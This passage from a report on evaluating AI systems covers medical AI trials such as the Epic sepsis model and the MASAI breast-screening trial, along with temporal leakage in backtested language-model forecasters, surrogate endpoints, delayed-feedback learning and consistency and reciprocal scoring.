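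The Michigan study was itself retrospective, though people often cite its result as a case of AI failing in the real world. The lower score came largely from a different definition of the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients. He was right that the definition matters, since a hospital buys a warning system to find cases its doctors haven't noticed.

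Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the c statistic, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The Michigan figure doesn't apply everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version produced c statistics from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

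#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adapt using its own past records. Epic reported c statistics of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Doctors saw alerts from the new version, while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

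| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| c statistic, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row uses thresholds at which each version catches 60% of cases. The new version performed about as well on new patients as Epic had claimed. All four systems had first adapted it to their own records, which probably helped, so a hospital that skips this step may not get the same accuracy.

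The comparison between versions may slightly favour the new one. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The new version's alerts could therefore make its predictions more likely to be counted as correct, which the silent version's alerts couldn't do. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

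A larger problem is that without a blood count, the new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in that period, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the share of cases caught there falls from 60% to 42%.

Doctors would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025 Epic said 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

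### The MASAI breast screening trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is among the strongest tests of a medical AI system so far, because it randomised over 100,000 women and then followed them to find cancers that screening had missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

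Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an early safety check of the first 80,033 women found that screening had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the result was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen.

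*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection for all the women. Identifying the interval cancers, which surfaced after a clear mammogram, took two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported them almost five years after the first woman joined.

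| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But detection figures alone couldn't show that the programme was missing fewer dangerous cancers, because the extra cancers found might have been harmless.

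The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit, 18% higher, narrowly meets that standard. The trial supports the claim that the AI group did about as well or better with far fewer readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* went further and announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time.

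The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though it partly depends on what the AI group's extra cancers were. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were detected at screening. The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the standard group had 355, although randomisation should have made the groups alike. Some of the 65 extra cancers were probably present in the standard group too and would surface later. Others may have been overdiagnosed. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 77%, only 3 points above standard screening.

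The types of cancer make that extreme case unlikely. Of the 76 additional cancers detected at screening, 53 were invasive. The other 23 hadn't spread beyond where they started, but about half of these were high-grade, and the number in the lowest grade didn't increase. Counting the cancers in both groups at the next screening round would give a better estimate of how many were overdiagnosed.

#### What stored mammograms couldn't have shown

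In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had already tested the idea behind the trial on old images. They ran an AI system on the last screening mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers, and two radiologists judged whether it had marked the right place.

A retrospective study can show that the system marks cancers that radiologists missed. But a mark only helps if a radiologist who doesn't know the outcome takes it seriously, and radiologists have to dismiss many marks to keep false alarms down. Old images also can't show whether a single radiologist becomes careless when a program has labelled a mammogram low-risk. The MASAI trial measured the combined effect of the program and the people using it.

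MASAI also recalled women whom standard screening might have cleared, and gave them further tests. When a system is tested on stored mammograms and marks a spot on the scan of a woman who wasn't recalled, there is no biopsy to check it against, so the mark counts as a false alarm unless she was later diagnosed with cancer. The trial hasn't shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

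### Language models in patient care

Tests of language models with real patients are newer, and most have measured something other than patients' health.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic, 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat, and it suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched each chat and never had to stop one for safety. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

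These figures are encouraging but hard to compare with a doctor's. The patient's own doctor received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as the right answer. That may also explain why reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses about equally. The doctors hadn't seen AMIE's treatment plans, and the reviewers rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study also excluded emergencies, mental health problems and people without a computer.

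*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of a tool based on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. At 16 clinics, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

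*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool, covered 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics. The doctors who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were also more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate if the clinician had used the tool (the odds were about 1.7 times as high for each).

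Patients didn't clearly benefit from the AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other). But it reversed the direction of the result, and a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs confirmation. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which could matter because each group had only about 100 failures.

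Several things could explain why better notes didn't lead to clearly better health. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and 57% in part. The tool may also have improved what clinicians wrote down more than what they did. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

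*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that depends less on written notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common diseases. This design produces results within days, but it measures the quality of the plan, not whether the patient recovered.

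### How large the drop is

*Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* is a systematic review of AI systems used to detect heart attacks from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It found a large difference between prospective and retrospective studies.

| | Retrospective studies | Prospective studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 66.2% |
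| Specificity | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| c statistic | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Out of 100 heart attacks, the systems missed about eight in retrospective studies and 34 in prospective ones. But the review compares different studies, which may have used different systems and patients, so the use of stored records may not explain the whole gap. The prospective c statistic also has a wide 95% interval, from 0.56 to 0.97.

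By contrast, *Artificial intelligence–enabled histology exhibits comparable accuracy to pathologists* reviewed systems that examine bowel tissue from people with ulcerative colitis and found higher sensitivity in prospective studies (98%) than in retrospective ones (92%). One possible reason is that laboratories prepare tissue slides fairly uniformly, so new slides look much like old ones.

Comparing the same system's retrospective and prospective accuracy is more informative, but the results vary just as much. The kidney model lost all its accuracy until Kwong and colleagues fixed the file format, while the second Epic model lost none. A hospital therefore can't estimate a system's prospective accuracy by subtracting a standard amount from a published retrospective figure, and has to test the system on its own patients.

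### Retrospective studies as a first filter

Retrospective studies are still the sensible place to start. *AI as an intervention* argues that because randomised trials are expensive, developers should first use existing data and silent trials to choose which models to put through one. A hospital with 20 candidate models could rule out most of them using stored records, test the best few in silent trials, and run a randomised trial only on the one that performs best.

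A poor result on stored records is often more informative than a good one. Most of the biases described above make a system look better, so a system that does badly despite them is unlikely to do well on new patients. The main exception is a system that finds cancers that radiologists overlooked, because those detections may be counted as false alarms when scored against the records.

Stored records are also useful for checking updates. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). This suggests the update would make little difference to the cancers radiologists miss,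 though only a test on new patients could confirm it.

Rare cases are also much easier to collect from existing records. Lång and colleagues gathered 429 interval cancers this way, whereas the MASAI trial observed 175 after screening nearly 106,000 women and following them for two years.

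## Testing forecasters on past events

Backtesting is forecasting's version of a retrospective study. An evaluator picks a past date, asks a forecaster to predict later events whose outcomes are now known, and allows only information published before that date. Evaluators can score the forecasts immediately, rather than waiting for questions to resolve as they must with ForecastBench.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, set the forecast date at 1 July 2026 and asked whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was over by then, but the question was fair because the Office for National Statistics didn't publish the figure until 13 August. Anyone who runs the test after that can score the forecast immediately.

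Investors have long backtested trading rules. A rule that buys companies priced below ten times their annual earnings uses only the figures it receives, so running it on data from 2016 is much like running it in 2016. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody can test a human trader this way, because she can't forget how the Brexit vote went. Language models can't forget either, but their training stops at some date, so they should know little about what happened afterwards.

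Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the chosen date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes how this can happen even when evaluators try to prevent it.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and an evaluator in 2025 includes this in a set of resolved questions. A forecaster who knows the test is from 2025 can work out the answer without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer must be no.

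Questions with a distant deadline often leak in the opposite direction. Like ForecastBench's question about Mars, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only as a yes. Suppose an evaluator has 100 such questions, and ten of the events have happened so far. If she keeps only the resolved questions, all ten answers are yes, and a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If another 30 events happen before their deadlines, the same forecaster will score 0.60 across all 100 questions.

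Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Perfect answers to a tenth of the questions could lower a forecaster's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18.

Testers can fix this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. The question about the Queen has met this condition since the day she would have turned 100, though current models learned of her death in training. The question about Sudan won't meet it until 2036.

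A different problem is that questions written from later news can hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset generated from news articles, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes.

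To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of these questions and tested it on later ones. The model had no documents to consult and couldn't have known about the events, yet it answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site. Evaluators can add altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer, but many of these are also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

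### Search results from the future

Forecasters need to look things up, so many backtests let them use a search engine with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages, and its ratings matched human ratings exactly on 76% of a sample, so these percentages are approximate.

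Some pages keep their original date when their owners update them. A search for information from before November 2021 about North Korean missiles returned a database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't always help. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, there probably wasn't one before 2024.

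El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had found the answer. A language model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only pages without later information, about the same as when it read no pages, and 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks. The average score would improve less over a whole backtest, because some questions have no page with a major leak and forecasters also read pages without leaks. But if scores improved this much on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.055, more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench.

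Search engines can also leak information about the future through the order of their results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page in such a list predated the cutoff, a forecaster could still use the order to infer what later became important.

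Some recent tests, such as *TimeSeek* (2026), still rely on date filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) added further defences, including a language model that removes suspicious results and a block on the websites used to resolve the questions. About 1.5% of the remaining results contained later information. If leaks are independent, a forecaster that reads 50 results has a 53% chance of seeing at least one leak.

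### What the model learned in training

AI companies publish a training cutoff for most models, but mainly to tell users when answers may be out of date. Later training on users' preferences can add information from after that date. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

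Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. The models still did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, with a gap of 52% in Brier score.

The safest fix is to use a model whose weights (the numbers set in training) date from before the events. A model's release date reliably limits the information it has, provided the company doesn't later change the model or add recent facts to its standing instructions. The four main models in *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that can replay a batch of live questions, came out before the batch opened on 14 September 2026, so their training data couldn't have included the outcomes. A fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out after the batch had resolved. Third parties report that its training data ends in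 April 2026, but accepting its score requires more trust because it depends on that date.

### Frozen archives

Saving web pages by the forecast date and leaving the copies unchanged keeps later edits out of the test. FutureSearch says it collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question while the answer is still unknown, and that its AI agents later search this collection without internet access. According to the company, its first set had about 150 questions, and its second had 1,500 and required about 15 million pages.

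Collecting pages in advance doesn't remove every leak. According to Wang and colleagues, FutureSearch's tool ranks results with a live Google search and then drops any page outside the collection, so later events can still affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues instead rank documents with a formula that uses only text from before the forecast date. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses a stored news archive, and releases 88 days of articles one day at a time to test how well an AI system updates its forecasts.

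An archive can also make a forecaster look worse than it would in live use, because the forecaster can't find anything the archive lacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions. The models searched an archive of about 20 million captured news pages, live web pages that a language model had screened for later information, or both. For questions about technology, health and culture, adding the screened web pages to the archive roughly doubled the benefit of searching. A plausible reason is that companies and regulators often publish the decisive information on their own sites.

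The archive also provides a check on the screening. On the Brier Index, where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3 without searching, 57.6 with the archive and 58.4 with both sources. Most of the improvement therefore came from pages known to have existed before the forecast date. Some models may still have known the outcomes from training, since most of them were released after 1 July. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the best score without searching was only 55.0, but a model that knew a few answers could also have scored that.

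### Hindcast

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, stored in monthly snapshots from January 2024 to January 2026. They asked nine models that predated the events to forecast 216 past Polymarket questions, and let each model search only posts and comments written before the forecast date. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179, while the ninth model's score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318.

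The archive is sound, but the choice of questions gives an advantage to forecasters who search. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which a language model found strong evidence on Reddit, and Wang and colleagues object that this evidence had to favour the side that later won. Suppose Reddit posts were no better than a coin flip, favouring the eventual winner in half of all markets. If an evaluator kept only that half, a forecaster who followed Reddit would be right every time.

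The real effect was much weaker, since the most accurate model got only 73% of the questions right. The language model that chose the questions also had more to read than these models, because it searched up to each market's closing date, a median of 23 days after the forecast date. But searching probably helps less on ordinary markets.

The entertainment results are more convincing because they go against this advantage. Most of these questions asked whether a song would reach number one on the US chart. Across eight models, searching changed 31 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, apparently because the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence. In sports, searching corrected 16 more answers than it made wrong.

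Hindcast's scores also don't carry over to live markets. Ye and colleagues selected almost equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets had ended in no. A forecaster who knew only this and always gave yes a 17% chance would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the full set but 0.35 on Hindcast, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

### Backtested and live results for the same system

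*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one of the few systems with published scores on both past and unresolved questions. On questions from two past ForecastBench rounds, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. On 64 markets that hadn't yet resolved, it scored 0.100, slightly better than the market, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without searching, it scored 0.361 on those markets. Leaked outcomes can't explain that gap, so it is good evidence that searching helps.

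The live score was no worse than the backtested one, which is reassuring, but the questions were different, and the live ones may have been easier. The live test also does not confirm that the system matches superforecasters, because none took part. In the backtest, the system beat the superforecasters by only 0.003. Leaked pages would account for that entire lead if they had improved the system's score by 0.1 on just 3% of the questions.

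*HindsightBench* (2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of AI trading agents fell by half for dates after the models' training cutoffs. Hindsight is a likely cause, though markets may also have been harder to trade in the later period.

FutureSearch also reports a live test, in which a simulated share portfolio based on forecasts it made in August 2025 returned 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500. But this is the company's own figure for one nine-month period, and it measures profit rather than the accuracy of probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the company's backtested scores are reliable.

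The best way to measure leakage would be to save a system's live forecasts, then backtest the same system on the same questions after they resolve. Any improvement beyond normal variation between runs would be due to leakage. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar test that repeats live forecasts with models trained later, but a later model may do better because it is more capable, so using the same model would give a clearer answer.

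### What backtests are good for

Backtesting works best for comparing versions of one system. If two versions use the same model, archive and questions, much of the leakage affects both and largely cancels out when their scores are compared. Using the same questions also removes differences in question difficulty, which Murphy found accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. A developer can therefore test a new prompt in an afternoon and discard it if it does worse.

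This comparison can still mislead if one version reads more search results. If 1.5% of results contain leaks, a version that reads five has a 7% chance of seeing a leak, and one that reads 50 has a 53% chance. The second could score higher because it finds more leaks, so developers should repeat the comparison with a frozen archive.

They should also use several forecast dates. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the US presidential election in 2024. A version that assumed the right winner would do well on all of those questions. A developer who tested only that period might mistake a lucky guess for skill.

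Backtests are much less reliable for comparing models with different training cutoffs, because the newer model may have learned some of the answers. Claims that an AI system beats people are even weaker if the people forecast live and the system was backtested. Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, against 70.8 for Cassi's on the same questions. But Cassi submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so only Murphy's system could have been exposed to leaked information.

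Backtests also cannot show how well the latest models forecast distant events. If a model's training ended in April 2026, a backtest run that December can cover at most eight months. Paleka and colleagues found that this window has been shrinking as companies train on more recent data and replace their models sooner. An older model allows a longer test, but the results may not apply to the model people use now.

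## The cost of slow feedback and the substitutes for waiting

If an outcome takes two years to arrive and a company releases a new AI model every two months, the company will have released twelve successors before anyone can score the first model. OpenAI's actual pace is not much slower. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in between. Excluding smaller and specialised versions, that is seven successors in nineteen months, or one every 2.7 months. At that rate, OpenAI would release about nine newer models before a two-year outcome arrived. Medical trials can take even longer. The MASAI trial took almost five years to report its interval cancers.

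### What carries over to a new model

A retired model's score is weak evidence about its successor, which may make different mistakes. But the same cases and outcomes can be used to test the successor. Suppose a hospital records a model's risk estimates for 2,000 patients in January 2025 and plans to check them two years later. Each time a new model comes out, the hospital can run it on the same January 2025 records. When the outcomes arrive, it can score all the models, including one released the month before. The hospital has to store the original inputs and keep later information away from every model. Keeping later information away is feasible with private medical records but harder with public events, which may appear in newer models' training data.

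Comparing the models' answers also helps. If two models give the same yes-or-no answer for 95% of patients, their accuracy across all the patients can differ by at most five percentage points. If the old model turns out to be 90% accurate, the new one must be between 85% and 95% accurate. If they agreed on only 70% of patients, the new model would have to be worse, with an accuracy between 60% and 80%.

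People may not respond to a new model as they did to the old one. Doctors may trust it more or ignore it, and only live use will show which.

### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analyse how much delay can cost someone who keeps making decisions while learning from the results. They measure the cost as regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

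$$R_n=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the learner's choice at step $t$ and $r_t$ gives the reward for each possible choice.

Suppose an algorithm's regret after $n$ decisions is at most $f(n)$ when feedback is immediate. If every result arrives $\tau$ steps late, the learner can keep the expected regret to at most

$$(\tau+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right).$$

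The method runs $\tau+1$ copies of the algorithm in rotation. With weekly decisions and a delay of one week, one copy decides in odd weeks and the other in even weeks, so each sees the result of its last decision before making its next one. But each copy learns from only half the results.

For many algorithms, $f(n)$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the delay multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\tau+1}$. A learner who decides weekly and waits two years for each result has $\tau=104$, and the delay makes her bound about ten times as high. To guarantee the same average regret per decision, she needs 105 times as many decisions.

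This bound covers the worst case, in which rewards can change in any way over time. If rewards are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, delay adds only a limited amount to the regret, roughly in proportion to the number of results outstanding at once. The added regret then comes mainly at the start, because old results remain relevant. When conditions change, delay may keep adding to the regret, because each result describes conditions that have already passed.

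Both results assume that the same choices remain available throughout, which isn't true for a hospital that replaces its AI model every two months. If the hospital retires every model before that model's first outcome arrives, it can learn about its current model only from what carries over from earlier models, or from something it can measure sooner.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement used in place of the outcome of interest, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. The best-known example of how this can go wrong is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The trial selected patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug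 or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they had suppressed the extra beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. Let $A$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. Once we know $S$, knowing $A$ must tell us nothing more about $Y$:

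$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S).$$

If extra heartbeats had met this criterion, a patient on one of the drugs would have had the same risk of death as an untreated patient with equally few extra beats. But the drugs could cause fatal heart rhythms. A surrogate can therefore predict the outcome well in untreated patients and still mislead us about a treatment.

The criterion can also fail when a treatment has no such side effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unrecorded factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Loyal customers, for example, click more and stay longer, so clicks predict who will stay. A redesign that gets everyone to click more doesn't make them loyal, and if it annoys them, engagement can rise while retention falls.

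Checking the criterion for a new treatment requires the outcomes the surrogate was meant to replace, so in practice researchers rely on surrogates that worked for earlier treatments. The new treatment may act differently. An evaluator who uses expert ratings of a new AI model's advice as a surrogate for patients' health takes the same risk.

### The surrogate index

Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early measurements, in the hope that together they capture more of a treatment's effect than any one of them would. Researchers first use older records, which include the final outcome, to estimate the surrogate index,

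$$\mu(S,X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid S,X],$$

where $S$ now stands for all the early measurements and $X$ for characteristics recorded before treatment. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new randomised experiment. The estimated long-term effect is

$$\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid A=1]-\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid A=0].$$

Suppose older records show that 10% of patients whose blood pressure is under control after a year have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 20% of other patients. In a new trial, 70% of patients treated with the help of an AI tool have their blood pressure under control after a year, compared with 50% of those treated without it. The predicted ten-year risks are $0.7\times10\%+0.3\times20\%=13\%$ with the tool and 15% without it. The researchers can therefore estimate that the tool reduces risk by two percentage points after one year of follow-up instead of ten.

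*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, nothing unrecorded may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which randomisation ensures. Second, the early measurements must meet Prentice's criterion, given the recorded characteristics. Third, the relationship between early measurements and outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. If the tool in the example broke the second assumption by also recommending a drug that raised everyone's risk by three points, the true risk would be 16% and the tool would be harmful. If better care had halved heart attack rates since the old records were made, breaking the third assumption, the benefit would be one point instead of two.

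Companies can check the method because their long-term outcomes take only months. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with actual revenue after 18 months. When the index used more than the first month of data, its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from actual revenue. Using the index to choose whom to target also worked, whereas using revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. The result is encouraging, but few early measurements are as closely related to death or disability as revenue in month three is to revenue in month 18.

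Simpler versions are common in industry. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on company practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric. This fails if the effect fades or reverses, as it might when customers try a new feature out of curiosity.

### Consistency checks

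Some forecasts are wrong whatever happens. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one number must be wrong, and nobody has to wait for the vote to know it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns rules like this into automatic tests. Writing $F(P)$ for the probability a forecaster gives to $P$, they include

$$F(P)+F(\text{not }P)=1,$$
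$$F(P)\le F(Q)\quad\text{if }P\text{ implies }Q,$$
$$F(P)+F(Q)=F(P\text{ or }Q)+F(P\text{ and }Q).$$

Correcting an inconsistency improves the Brier score whatever the outcome. A forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing has squared errors that total 0.41 if it passes and 0.61 if it fails. Lowering both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, reduces these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The improvement is only 0.005, even though the original probabilities added up to 110%. Most forecasting error has other sources. Forecasts of 99% and 1%, for example, are consistent but can still be badly wrong.

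Consistency tests are therefore useful for finding faults, but passing them doesn't show that a model is accurate. Developers can also train a model to pass the tests without improving its knowledge of the world.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing people with strong track records into two separate groups and scoring each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, each forecaster's best strategy is to do the same. The organiser can pay forecasters immediately, even for a question about the next century.

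They tested the incentive on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They recruited 1,284 participants online and randomly divided them into three groups. One competed for prizes under the Brier score, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by the outcome, and better than no scoring. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, scoring by the outcome did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

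The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do. It can't show that a panel's median is right about events decades away, because the superforecasters were predicting the following month. If both groups share a mistaken belief, reciprocal scoring will reward them for agreeing on it.

The rule also discourages dissent. A forecaster who believes that a risk is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 3%, gets her best score by saying 3%. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem because someone in the other group will probably have the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the median moves only if enough of them find the article and are persuaded by it. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on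 answers with a friend in the other group, so organisers need to keep members anonymous.

### Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

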